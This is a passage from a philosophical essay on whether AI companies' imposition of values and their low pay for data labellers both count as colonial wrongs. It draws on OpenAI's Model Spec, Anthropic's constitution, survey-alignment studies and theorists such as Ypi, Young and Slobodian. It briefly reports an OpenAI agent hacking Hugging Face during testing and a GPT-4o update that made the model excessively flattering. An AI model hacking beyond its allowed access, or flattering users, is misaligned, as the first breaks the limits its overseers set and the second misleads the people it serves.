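The woman in Addis Ababa installed the chatbot herself. OpenAI chose its values and she had no say, so the first two conditions hold. But she can close the app, ask her aunt, or type that her household makes such decisions together. As long as those options are easy, the advice is presumptuous but not imposed. OpenAI gives a similar case in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets them correct it. If the chatbot told the woman "I have treated this as your decision alone," she could easily correct it too. Her position would be much worse if a government office replaced its advisers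 with the same chatbot and required a session before issuing her papers.

Schools can leave pupils no choice about using an AI system. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. If a ministry elsewhere went further and ordered every school to use one company's model for homework, pupils could not avoid it. Parents would have some say in adopting the model if the ministry answered to voters and held hearings, but they would have none in the rules the company wrote for it.

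OpenAI's policy allows such national versions to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. This would stop a ministry from making the model praise the ruling party, which protects pupils from values their own government might impose. But if a country's historians and OpenAI disagree about what counts as a balanced account of a war of independence, OpenAI decides. Schools have always taught values through textbooks, which parents can read and a ministry can send back for revision. A chatbot produces a new answer for each pupil, so nobody can check all the answers in advance.

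A model that follows norms the user has asked for does not seem to impose anything. Many Jains avoid root vegetables for religious reasons, and a model that leaves them out at a Jain cook's request is following her own values. Problems arise when someone else chooses the norms or the model guesses them. A father who writes the standing instructions for his teenage daughter's account imposes his values on her, with the company's help. A model that guesses a user's norms from her name or country may apply the majority's morality to someone who rejects it. OpenAI's rules exclude some guesses of this kind. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an example in which a user says he is a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still report the views of both supporters and critics unless he asks for a partisan answer,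 and OpenAI labels a reply bad if it silently takes the Democratic side.

A hidden content filter meets the conditions most fully. For example, a social network might secretly withhold posts mentioning same-sex couples while still showing each author her own post as normal. She can't object to the filter, appeal against it or switch networks because of it, since she doesn't know it exists. Chatbots also have filters, such as detectors like those the Kenyan workers helped develop, and Varshney objects that communities can't adapt general-purpose filters to their own context.

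OpenAI promises to indicate when ChatGPT leaves content out of a reply for legal reasons, and to state the type of information and the reason. People who can see a filter can contest it or switch to another product. But the promise covers only legally required omissions in OpenAI's own products. It would also be hard to give such notice for text that developers removed before training, because the model has no record of it.

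### Moral absolutism as a colonial mechanism

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that earlier decolonial work on AI neglected morality. He adopts five colonial mechanisms from Tacheva and Ramasubramanian: the extraction of labour, materials and data; the replacement of human decisions by biased automated ones; the sorting of people into crude social categories; surveillance; and containment, meaning the use of AI to police who belongs where. He adds a sixth, moral absolutism, which arises in alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. His criticism is only partly fair. Birhane had already objected to the values built into imported technology, and Mohamed and colleagues, whom Varshney quotes, had described the power of colonial centres to impose norms. But they did not examine how developers train a language model to tell right from wrong.

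His argument begins with colonial rule, which changed what colonised people believed to be right. He thinks this was one of its aims. He quotes Igboin's account of how colonial rule weakened the communal outlook that had defined African life. In India, colonisers presented Western philosophy as the rational, secular default and Hindu thought as its irrational opposite.

The second premise is that alignment also passes on the model provider's beliefs about right and wrong. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, once used an instruction to choose the "more ethical and moral" answer and to avoid toxicity, racism and sexism. Varshney grants that such aims are hard to oppose, but he thinks they are too general to be neutral, because a developer still has to decide to whom the model should be helpful or harmless.

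His third premise is that providers treat their own ethics as universally correct and leave no room for moral variety. He offers three grounds for this:

- The providers of closed models let customers use a model over the internet but do not let them remove its moral training.
- The companies start from Western moral philosophy, whose main schools look for acts, outcomes or ideals that are right everywhere.
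- Alignment depends on explicit instructions, while many traditions teach morality indirectly. Hindus facing a dispute between a father and a son may reason from a similar father and son in one of the epics, and this kind of teaching is hard to turn into a rule.

Varshney concludes that such a provider acts as a metropole, the ruling centre of an empire. As an alternative, he proposes the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, right conduct that depends on a person's role and circumstances. It exists alongside *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, the goods common to everyone, such as truthfulness and not harming living beings. A soldier who believes in not harming living beings can still kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor who believes in truthfulness may lie to protect a patient from shock.

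The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Moral absolutism differs from imposition, because people in every country might have helped to write a universal rule and be free to leave it. A rule that varies by place can still be imposed. If a company gave each country a model that reflected the morality of its majority, a gay teenager in a hostile country would have no more say than before. Varshney's evidence that customers cannot retrain closed models bears directly on the third premise. His evidence about Western philosophy shows whose values people receive, but not that they are unable to refuse them.

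### Whether some limits should be fixed

Without fixed limits, an AI company would have to let its model help with anything that some user or community approved of. Varshney briefly answers this objection by citing an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that models with few controls add negligible risk. He adds that dismantling "paternalistic arguments" like this objection is itself part of undoing coloniality.

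The first reply depends on what models can do, and the models he names, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions a more recent case, in which an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Such a case makes it harder to assume that the risk is negligible. The second reply is unconvincing because paternalism means restricting people for their own good, whereas a company that refuses to explain how to poison a reservoir is protecting the people who drink from it.

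Varshney accepts that some goods are common to everyone and says that recent lists of AI harms already cover them, so he and AI companies disagree mainly about how far these common goods extend and who decides. Limits that protect third parties are the easiest to defend, because without them a user could harm people who had no say in it. Limits on how a user runs her own life need a stronger defence. A chatbot protects nobody else when it won't discuss a religious fast with a healthy adult, or when it steers every question about arranged marriage towards refusing the match.

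Communities can impose values too. Varshney acknowledges the criticism that portraying Hinduism as tolerant and open overlooks the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. He also notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. A developer who took a community's norms from its most powerful members would help them impose those norms on everyone else in it.

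### Whose survey answers models resemble

Researchers can test part of Varshney's claim, that aligned models carry Western values, by giving models the questions that pollsters ask national samples. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced an early example, GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, the researchers compared the probability that a model assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score was one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ.

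If a model gives "agree" a probability of 95% and 90% of people in a country agree, their answers have a similarity score of about 0.92, where 1 means identical. For a country where 60% agree, the score is about 0.63. The model favours the majority's answer in both countries, so a low score can reflect excessive certainty as well as a foreign opinion.

The Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model how someone from China or Russia would answer, its answers became more similar to those of people in that country, though some relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

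The model in that experiment is now obsolete, but later work found a similar tilt in other models. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the three newest models to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages. The answers changed with the language of the prompt, and changed more when the prompt named a culture, but they stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

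Comparing models with countries through survey questions is a fragile method. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers shifted when the format of the questions changed, and that a model's agreement with a country on some topics did not predict agreement on others. Prompts asking a model to take on a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A ranking of countries by similarity to one model therefore deserves little trust. The broader pattern has more support, because different teams found it with different surveys and models, but none of these studies covers models released in 2026.

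Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found that models less aligned with the values of rich Western countries gave more varied answers, but were 2% to 4% more likely to produce statements that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender equality. This supports keeping some fixed limits, although a critic who regards human-rights charters as Western products would not accept them as a neutral standard.

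Even a reliable similarity score would not measure imposition. An Ethiopian who consults a model out of curiosity has no values imposed on them, even if the model's answers all match Dutch opinion. A government could also impose a model that perfectly matched the average Ethiopian opinion on Ethiopians who disagree with that average.

### Who writes the rules

The rules of conduct for models have identifiable authors, unlike the mass of training text behind some of these resemblances. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that a cross-company group approves the final version. OpenAI also takes public comments, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people, but the decision stays inside the company. Infobae describes a hierarchy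 in which OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model within the limits set by both.

The Model Spec contains a few hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and a larger set of defaults, which users or developers can change. OpenAI defends this arrangement by pointing out that people often cannot agree on one morally correct answer. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave users room, and the adjustable defaults make Varshney's claim that providers allow no moral variety too strong for OpenAI in 2026. But the company still decides which rules are hard, and its defaults apply to everyone who never thinks to change them.

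Designing an AI system to withhold moral judgment is itself a moral choice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply supplies the plan, and a reply that first asks the user to justify the business ethically breaks OpenAI's rules. A person who thinks selling tobacco is sinful would not see a cheerful business plan as neutral. She can ask the system for moral objections, but other users won't get them unless they ask too.

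OpenAI has become more explicit about how it treats cultural difference. When it began offering partnerships to governments in 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described how far it would customise ChatGPT for each country as a big question. OpenAI later answered by letting tone vary while keeping facts fixed, the division that would govern the school case. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it reorganised its rules around five values, including human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own choices. According to Infobae, it removed most of its detailed style guidance because replies should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, and it added principles on following relevant social norms.

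These changes accommodate culture mainly through the individual user. thezvi quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but the user makes the choice. This helps protect the woman in Addis Ababa from a chatbot that substitutes its judgment for hers. But it does not make the model take her household into account unless she brings it up, so the default may not change much on the point she objected to.

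Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of the version published in January 2026. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This approach is closer to the context-sensitive judgement that Varshney hopes for. It is also harder to contest, because a user who dislikes an answer can more easily point to a specific rule than to a flaw of character.

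Varshney criticised Anthropic's 2023 constitution for drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he considers an example of moral universalism. The constitution also included principles that favoured answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience, which is evidence against his view that the company is indifferent to other moralities. But the model still had to estimate what such an audience would find offensive, and models asked to represent other nations sometimes resort to stereotypes.

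Published rules only partly show which values reach users. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. CNA reported that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the rules either. A company can therefore spread a value that its rule-writers rejected. The first condition still holds, because the company chose the training and released the resulting model.

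### Imposition without an underpaid worker

A company can impose values without underpaying anyone. Suppose a firm in Oslo licenses every text it trains on and pays the writers generously. Ten well-paid employees write the model's rules, and another AI system rates its outputs by those rules. The firm sells the model to a health ministry in southern Africa, which requires every public clinic to use it when staff tell patients about a terminal illness. The firm's rules put the patient's right to know first, so the model instructs nurses to inform a patient before anyone else, although in her family the eldest relatives would hear first and decide together how to tell her. Most companies, unlike this one, have used human raters, and raters who must follow a company's guidelines may have their own grievance about whose judgement counts.

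The patient had no say in the rules and has no other clinic to go to. The firm chose the rules and the ministry made them unavoidable, so both owe her a justification. They might have a good one, since some patients want to know their diagnosis before their relatives do and would otherwise never hear the truth. But the dispute would still be about who should learn of a diagnosis, and the firm could not settle that by raising wages or paying more for data.

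The patient's complaint would be the same if everyone who helped train the AI rater had earned a good salary. Much of the industry today may use raters that learned their judgement from earlier models, which underpaid people helped to train, but that would give those workers a separate claim. A hidden filter needs even less labour, since two well-paid engineers can write a list of banned words in an afternoon.

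## The argument for keeping the two complaints apart

A company can underpay people to outline potholes in images without imposing values on anyone, or pay everybody well and still impose its values on patients who have no other clinic. But colonial rule usually involved both wrongs. Many useful words cover more than one thing, so anyone who asks critics to stop calling both wrongs "colonial" has to show that the shared word causes trouble.

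### Three features of colonialism and five forms of oppression

Daniel Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, whose account of colonialism Mollema adopts, did not intend it as a strict definition. He warns that a narrow definition would exclude communities that regard their treatment as colonial, and that a broad one would take in almost any unequal relation between countries. He therefore names three features that regularly come up when people describe colonialism:

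- Domination means that one people subjugates another, generally by denying it self-determination and ruling it from a separate jurisdiction.
- Cultural imposition means that the colonial power tries to impose its own culture and customs. It may believe that its culture is superior, want to spread a religion, or hope to tighten its political control.
- Exploitation includes the slave trade, the taking of natural resources and cultural property, exploitative trade and the forcible introduction of capitalist production.

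A colonial power could combine economic exploitation and imposed values in different proportions. It could ban a language to keep order while gaining little from the speakers' labour, or ship out a region's copper while leaving its religion alone.

In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) drew a sharper line between economic and cultural wrongs. She wrote about groups in the United States that social movements described as oppressed, such as women, Black Americans, gay men and old people. Theorists who looked for one condition common to all these groups had argued about whose oppression was more fundamental. Young instead treated oppression as a family of five conditions: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

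In her account, exploitation steadily transfers the results of one social group's labour to the benefit of another. Cultural imperialism concerns meaning. As Ryan (2022) explains in a book review, a society's dominant ways of thinking set the norms that determine who belongs and who counts as "Other". Young borrows the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's phrase "double consciousness" for the feeling of always looking at oneself through other people's eyes. The woman in Addis Ababa might recognise this feeling if she had to begin every conversation with a chatbot by explaining that her family makes decisions together.

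A group can suffer one of these conditions or several at once, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023). Young had a political reason for separating them, because some Marxists had treated racism and sexism as effects of class domination, and feminists and anti-racists disagreed. A critic of AI who said that complaints about foreign values were really complaints about money would be making a similar reduction. But Young still called all five conditions "oppression". Her work supports distinguishing exploitation from imposed values, and it also shows that a writer can do this carefully while keeping a common name.

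Young's concept of cultural imperialism is broader than value imposition. She thinks people can be oppressed without an oppressor, through the habits and assumptions of well-meaning people doing their jobs. Values are imposed only if they trace to some party's choices. If a chatbot treats marriage for love as normal, and its makers did not notice and could not reasonably have noticed, Young could still call the result oppressive, but nobody would have imposed it.

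### What makes colonialism wrong in itself

Some defenders of empire have argued that colonial rule could be good if it was gentle and efficient. Philosophers have therefore asked whether colonialism would be wrong even without the killing, enslavement and theft that came with it. If some feature makes colonialism wrong in itself, one can test the colonial label in AI by checking whether low pay or imposed values have that feature.

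In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because colonisers create and uphold a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. They can do so through how they make the rules, the content of the rules, or both. She rejects an obvious alternative, that the wrong lies in taking land that belonged to others, partly because colonisers' own apologists used theories of land rights. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, for example, thought that hunters and herders occupied more land than they needed and had no reason to complain if more industrious nations settled on part of it.

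She compares colonial rule to a forced marriage. A woman's parents push her into marrying a man who drinks and bullies her, then regret it, end the marriage and make her marry someone richer and kinder. The second husband is better, but she again had no say in the choice. In the same way, a colonial government that improved people's lives would still wrong them if it gave them no say in its creation. Agreement obtained by deception does not remove this wrong. In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, but the Māori text guaranteed them the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what sovereignty means.

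Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, tests this account with an imaginary case in which Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking, and then governs it justly, with civil liberties and equal votes for everyone. Ypi has to say that the takeover is wrong because it lacked consent, and Valentini asks whose consent was missing. If Sweden needed the agreement of every Canadian, then the ordinary Swedish government would be colonial too, since it rules over anarchists who never agreed to its laws. If Sweden needed the agreement of Canada as a body, then a dictatorship would have the same right to refuse a takeover that its subjects wanted.

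One could limit this protection to reasonably just societies. Canada would then have a complaint against Sweden. But Valentini thinks many colonised societies probably fell short of that standard, as their colonisers did, so much of actual colonialism would not involve this wrong. She concludes that colonialism was abhorrent for countless reasons, including racism, murder and exploitation, but that it involved no distinctive procedural wrong.

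In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that the wrong underlying the others was the "nonautonomy assumption". Colonisers regarded the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs, much as the law regards children. In Agrawal and Buchanan's view, this assumption made possible or provided the basis for the most serious of the other wrongs, severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation. Because people can hold such an assumption without governing a colony, they think it also explains what critics mean by neocolonialism, and by internal colonialism, the colonial treatment of groups within a country's own borders.

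Daniel Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replied in February that they had changed the subject. Ypi wanted to know what would be wrong even with benign colonialism, while Agrawal and Buchanan asked which wrong was the source of the rest. Weltman also doubts that they found the source, and he offers three colonial ventures that began without the assumption:

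- King James I's charter for Virginia claimed a fifth of the gold and silver that colonists mined and called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages". But it also let the colonists issue coins to make trade with them easier, which presupposed that they could bargain.
- France used a diplomatic quarrel, in which the ruler of Algiers had hit the French consul in the face, as a pretext for invading Algeria. A blow from someone whom the French regarded as a child would have been less of an insult.
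- Japan colonised Korea largely to protect its own sovereignty and extend its influence. Its colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers because it treated Koreans as potential citizens.

The Virginian example is not fully convincing. A king could have thought people capable of trade but not of government, just as a parent may trust a twelve-year-old to buy bread but not to run the household. The Korean example is stronger, since the colonial government there was arguing with people who did hold something like the assumption. If Weltman is right about even one of the three, colonial powers could exploit people without first deciding they were incapable of running their own lives.

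### Whether low pay alone would count as colonial

Suppose the Kenyan labellers' only complaint was their pay of less than two dollars an hour, and the work was harmless, the contract was clear and the chatbot's values suited them.

Ypi's account would not make this colonial. She describes colonialism as a relation between political communities, and a contract between a firm and its employees is not one. An employer in Nairobi could pay a neighbour the same wage. Ypi does allow a charge of neocolonialism where commercial relations between countries deny equality and reciprocity and secure strategic advantages for the stronger side's companies. She thinks such arrangements differ from the British and Dutch East India companies only in degree. To call the labellers' case neocolonial in this sense, a critic would have to show how Kenya came to accept the terms on which foreign technology firms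 operate there. The complaint that India, Indonesia and South Africa made about the 2019 declaration on data flows is closer to what Ypi describes than a complaint about the labellers' pay.

Valentini counts exploitation among the wrongs that occur both inside and outside colonies, so she would have no reason to call low pay by itself colonial. Agrawal and Buchanan would want to know why the pay was low. A manager who said that Kenyans would only waste a higher wage would be making the nonautonomy assumption. A manager who paid little because the labour market allowed it would not need that assumption. A company that hires people to make thousands of careful judgements also seems to assume that they are competent adults.

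Low pay alone therefore fails all these tests. Imposed values come somewhat closer to meeting them. A company that writes rules for people who have no say in them and no way out does what Ypi objects to in how colonial rules were made, although buying software is hardly the same as joining a political association. A developer who believes that some community cannot safely make its own moral judgements comes close to making the nonautonomy assumption.

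This result should not count too heavily against critics of low pay. Ypi deliberately imagined a benign colonialism, without exploitation, to find out what would still be wrong with it. She acknowledges that an account of colonial brutality "would capture most of the wrong". People who call a wage colonial are usually thinking of plantations and mines, and they have good historical reason to.

### The objection in three steps

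The separation objection can grant all of this. It concerns what happens when people use one label for two wrongs, and it has three premises:

1. Exploitation can occur without value imposition, and value imposition can occur without exploitation.
2. Each wrong has its own remedy. Better pay, safer work and payment for data answer exploitation. A say in the rules, or a realistic way to avoid them, answers value imposition.
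3. A label that covers both leads people to choose the wrong remedy, or to choose none.

The conclusion is that critics should make the two complaints separately. One can accept this conclusion and still think that both wrongs are grave, or that the same company commits both.

An invented case makes the first two premises easier to judge. A country's land registry requires anyone disputing an inheritance to consult an AI assistant before making a claim. A foreign company supplies the assistant and employs 1,000 local raters, each for 2,000 hours a year. Everyone agrees that $6 an hour would be fair, and the company pays either $2 or $6.

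The raters follow written rules about which advice is better, including one for siblings who have inherited a farm. In one version of the case, the company's staff abroad wrote the rule, and the assistant recommends selling the farm and dividing the money. In the other, a board elected by the country's adults wrote it, and the assistant recommends leaving the farm with whoever works it, as long as the others may come back to live there.

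| Hourly pay | Who writes the rules | Yearly wage bill | Exploitation | Value imposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Company staff abroad | $4 million | Yes | Yes |
| $6 | Company staff abroad | $12 million | No | Yes |
| $2 | Local elected board | $4 million | Yes | No |
| $6 | Local elected board | $12 million | No | No |

The raters work two million hours a year, so a shortfall of $4 an hour comes to $8 million, or $8,000 for each of them. If the company pays it, a rater's yearly income rises from $4,000 to $12,000, but the assistant still tells the family to sell the farm. If the company instead hands its rules to the board, the advice changes, but the raters are still $8 million short. A rater who also inherits land may suffer both wrongs, one as an employee and the other as a claimant, and neither reform would settle both complaints.

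The board doesn't have to please everyone. A sister who wants her share in cash may hate its rule, but she can vote against the members who wrote it. The sister who wants to keep the farm has no vote on who writes the company's rule.

The wrongs also differ in how one would measure them. Butt discusses a similar problem with reparations. Some historians argue that the descendants of colonised peoples are better off than they would have been without any contact with the colonisers. Butt replies that it may be better to compare their position with what would have followed from fully consensual contact, free of domination and exploitation. For the raters, the equivalent comparison is with a fair contract, and the difference is a sum of money. For the families, the comparison is with rules they had a share in making, and the difference between selling a farm and keeping it can't be expressed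 as a sum of money.

### What the case takes for granted

The case assumes that a wage can be fair. Vrousalis, who explains exploitation by the power that owners have over vulnerable workers, might say that the raters' employer exploits them even at $6 an hour. Young would have a similar doubt, because she argues that redistributing goods cannot end exploitation while the institutions that transfer one group's labour to another stay the same and re-create the inequality. She thinks ending it requires changes in who makes decisions and how people divide the work.

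If Young is right, the remedy for exploitation begins to resemble the remedy for imposed values. If the raters took over the company, they would set their own pay and also write the rules about farms, so one reform would change both. This weakens the claim that each wrong has its own remedy, but the two wrongs still have different victims. A thousand raters would still be a tiny part of the population, and everyone else who disputes an inheritance would have to live with the raters' rules.

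The case also assumes that the board controls only the assistant's advice. A board with authority over the whole contract could set wages too. Whether one institution can repair both wrongs therefore depends on how much authority it has, and the invented numbers don't show how much it would get in practice.

Low-paid raters also work in rich countries. NBC News reported in May 2023 that contractors in the United States were labelling data and rating answers for OpenAI at $15 an hour, without benefits. In September 2025, The Guardian reported that American raters who checked answers from Google's Gemini models through a contractor started at about $16 an hour. Both rates were more than twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and far above what the Kenyan labellers earned, so it is less clear that the pay was unfair. But Ruth Sample's test, whether a worker can meet basic needs, applies in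 Kansas City as well as in Nairobi. A rater in Kansas City who can't afford a doctor has the same kind of complaint, though the company that benefits is American and he is free to ignore its chatbot.

Critics could call this internal colonialism. Young observed that menial work in the United States still tended to go to Black and Latino workers, and evidence of the same pattern among raters would begin to support the label. Without such evidence, the complaint is about pay and benefits, and calling it colonial adds nothing.

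### Slobodian's case against the language of empire

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, distrusts the label for a different reason. In *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter named after the Indonesian city where leaders of Asian and African states met in 1955, he argues that it misdescribes both empires and technology companies. He welcomes the way talk of empire has led critics to pay more attention to power, land and energy, where they used to describe the internet as a form of mind control. But he thinks the comparison becomes less convincing when they push it further.

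One of his examples is the *Requerimiento*, a text that Spanish conquerors read to people in the Americas in a language they did not understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias compare it with the terms and conditions that internet users accept. Slobodian points out that people under colonial rule could hardly miss their subordination, while most people don't notice the harvesting of their data until somebody tells them. This objection is strongest against data colonialism as a description of everyone's life online, but it has little force against the Kenyan labellers' complaint, because the labellers knew what they were earning and reading.

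He also thinks that empires usually tried to rule cheaply, through local authorities and merchants, rather than by the central command and crushing force that critics imagine. Historians call such intermediaries compradors. Slobodian thinks writers on data colonialism have neglected them, and the AI industry seems to have its own. An outsourcing company recruits the labellers, and a ministry may decide that every school must use a foreign model. In the invented case, the land registry made the assistant compulsory. Anyone who blames only the foreign company will overlook the officials, who may be easier to vote out.

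Unlike the people colonised by the East India Company, many technology users own shares in the firms that collect their data. Slobodian notes that more than half of Americans have a stake in the stock market, often through pensions, and that technology firms make up much of its value. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", because they are exploited but also benefit. He adds that they get real pleasure from their phones, and that critics who dismiss this pleasure struggle to explain why so many people don't want to be liberated. He limits the point about shares to the Global North; a data labeller in Nairobi, for example, is unlikely to have a pension fund that owns shares in Alphabet.

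Slobodian wants critics to use more economic language, and he prefers "the practical terminology of walkout and strike" to talk of serfs and emperors. Following the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, he sees class formation in online workers finding one another and learning to cope with faceless platforms. He also mentions data trusts and platform cooperatives, which would give people a share in ownership and decisions.

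These terms suit the complaint about pay well, since the 1,000 raters could strike for their $8 million. They help less with imposed values, because the family with the farm does not work for the company and so cannot strike. Employees can sometimes strike for moral ends, and Slobodian himself cites engineers at Google and Meta who opposed their employers' contracts with the Pentagon. But those engineers were objecting to what they helped to make, while users of a compulsory system would need votes, courts or an appeal. If critics replaced the colonial vocabulary with an economic one, the complaint about values could easily drop out of the discussion, which defenders of the separation objection have no reason to want either.

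Slobodian concedes that the word "empire" can rouse people, making the public more alert to discrimination by algorithms and channelling anger about gas generators beside a data centre or cobalt mines in a person's home province. He thinks the time for such polemic has passed, now that public support for AI is falling. Those who still need to recruit supporters may disagree, since a speaker at a rally has different needs from someone drafting a contract.

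### Whether one name hides two wrongs

Critics of AI often already sort their complaints into categories. Mohamed and colleagues use separate headings, Birhane gives economic and cultural objections in turn, and the reviewers in *Arbor* recommend different names. The claim that critics can't see the difference is therefore false of the careful ones. But they don't always divide the complaints where the separation objection would, and a reader who wanted to match remedies to harms would have to subdivide a heading such as "dispossession".

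One word can cover several issues without hiding the differences between them. "Divorce" covers the end of a marriage, the division of property and the custody of children, but a judge doesn't treat a generous payment as settling where the children will live. Courts keep these questions distinct because they have separate procedures for each. People who apply "colonialism" to AI have no such procedures, so the word keeps their complaints distinct only if they go on to ask for something specific.

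A broad label can also suggest a remedy that a narrow one would not. Butt argues that people who count cultural imposition as part of colonialism have a strong reason to bring non-Western writers into academic work on the subject, as part of righting the wrong. People who think of colonialism only as economic exploitation and violence will miss this reason. Similarly, an AI company that accepted the colonial charge as a whole might ask who writes its rules, a question that a complaint about wages would never have led it to ask.

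The better evidence for the objection comes from the remedies that the word "colonial" suggests. Colonies won independence, so people who call an industry colonial may conclude that local control will fix it. Slobodian describes steps in this direction, such as Brazil's push to keep data and data centres in the country. But local control could improve the rules and leave wages unchanged, as it does when the elected board takes over and the raters still earn $2 an hour. A company could even exploit the confusion by setting up a board, probably for far less than $8 million a year, and announcing that it had decolonised its product.

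Many writers on colonialism know this danger. Slobodian reports that critics who follow Quijano distrust national solutions, because new elites can take over the data and leave the old inequalities in place. Ypi thinks that justice has not been restored in former French colonies in Africa that are formally independent but still depend on France. By contrast, she thinks that nobody is currently committing an injustice in Guadeloupe and Martinique, which remain French but whose residents have full political rights. On her view, decolonisation requires equal terms, which independence may or may not bring.

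Sometimes the label "colonial" leads to no remedy. Slobodian quotes the journalist Karen Hao's line "when people rise, empires fall" and objects that empires fall for many reasons and that what follows often brings new problems. A ministry can't use such a slogan to decide what to put in a contract. But slogans against exploitation are often just as vague, and one can't blame the word "colonial" for that.

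An experiment could test the claim that the label "colonial" misleads people. Researchers could give two groups the same account of the raters and the land registry, describe it as colonial to only one group, and ask both which changes they would support. If the group that saw the label chose local control and overlooked wages more often than the other group, that would support the objection much better than examples can.

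### Whether separable wrongs are separate in fact

The four combinations in the invented case show that neither wrong is part of the definition of the other, but not how often the wrongs occur apart. Similarly, one can imagine a country with heavy smoking and little lung cancer, but that is not evidence about whether smoking causes the disease.

In *Unruly Categories*, Young raised a similar worry about the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who had distinguished the redistribution of wealth from the recognition of cultural difference. Young had herself separated exploitation from cultural imperialism, but she thought Fraser had gone further and set economics against culture. In Young's view, the material effects of an economy are inseparable from culture, and Fraser's dilemmas came more from her abstract framework than from the movements she described. Young preferred to use more categories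 and ask how each relates to a particular group. In *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, Fraser replied that the division between a social left and a cultural left was real and that she had not invented it.

Both could be right, because political movements can be separate even if the wrongs they oppose are connected. In AI, one organisation may campaign for the raters' wages while another campaigns for models that respect local customs, and the two may never meet. That would leave open whether the low wages and the foreign rules have a common source.

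Exploitation and value imposition could be different wrongs with different remedies and still share a cause, such as one company's control of a market or an old inequality between countries. Diabetes, for example, can damage a person's eyes and kidneys. Either organ can fail while the other stays healthy, and each has its own specialists and operations, yet controlling the patient's blood sugar protects both. If doctors never discussed the two kinds of damage together because they are separable, they would miss the most useful treatment.

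Agrawal and Buchanan distinguish the economic injustice of colonialism from the nonautonomy assumption, which they argue facilitated that injustice or provided its basis. Weltman's examples suggest that the connection was looser than they think, since colonisers could exploit people for gold, prestige or security without making that assumption. Critics who want to treat low wages and foreign rules as a single colonial problem therefore need evidence that the same arrangements in the AI industry produce both, and that changing them would reduce both.

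## The reply that exploitation and imposed values belong to one colonial system

Decolonial writers argue that colonial rule ranked the world's peoples, and that this ranking determined both who did the worst-paid work and whose judgement counted. If AI companies still operate within that ranking, the labeller in Nairobi and the woman in Addis Ababa are complaining about two of its effects, low wages and foreign rules. This linkage reply to the separation objection connects the extraction of labour and data with authority over AI values closely enough for critics to attack them together.

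### Quijano's coloniality of power

Quijano (2007), in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, observes that after European rule had collapsed almost everywhere, the world's exploited people still came mostly from the groups that colonisers had classified as inferior races. He calls the pattern behind this the coloniality of power. Colonisers created categories such as "whites", "Indians" and "Negroes" and then treated them as facts of nature.

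Colonial economies contained wage earners, independent peasants, merchants, serfs and slaves, and race largely determined people's places in them. In Muldoon and Wu's summary of Quijano's work, wages and powerful positions were associated with being white, while slavery and serfdom were for everyone else.

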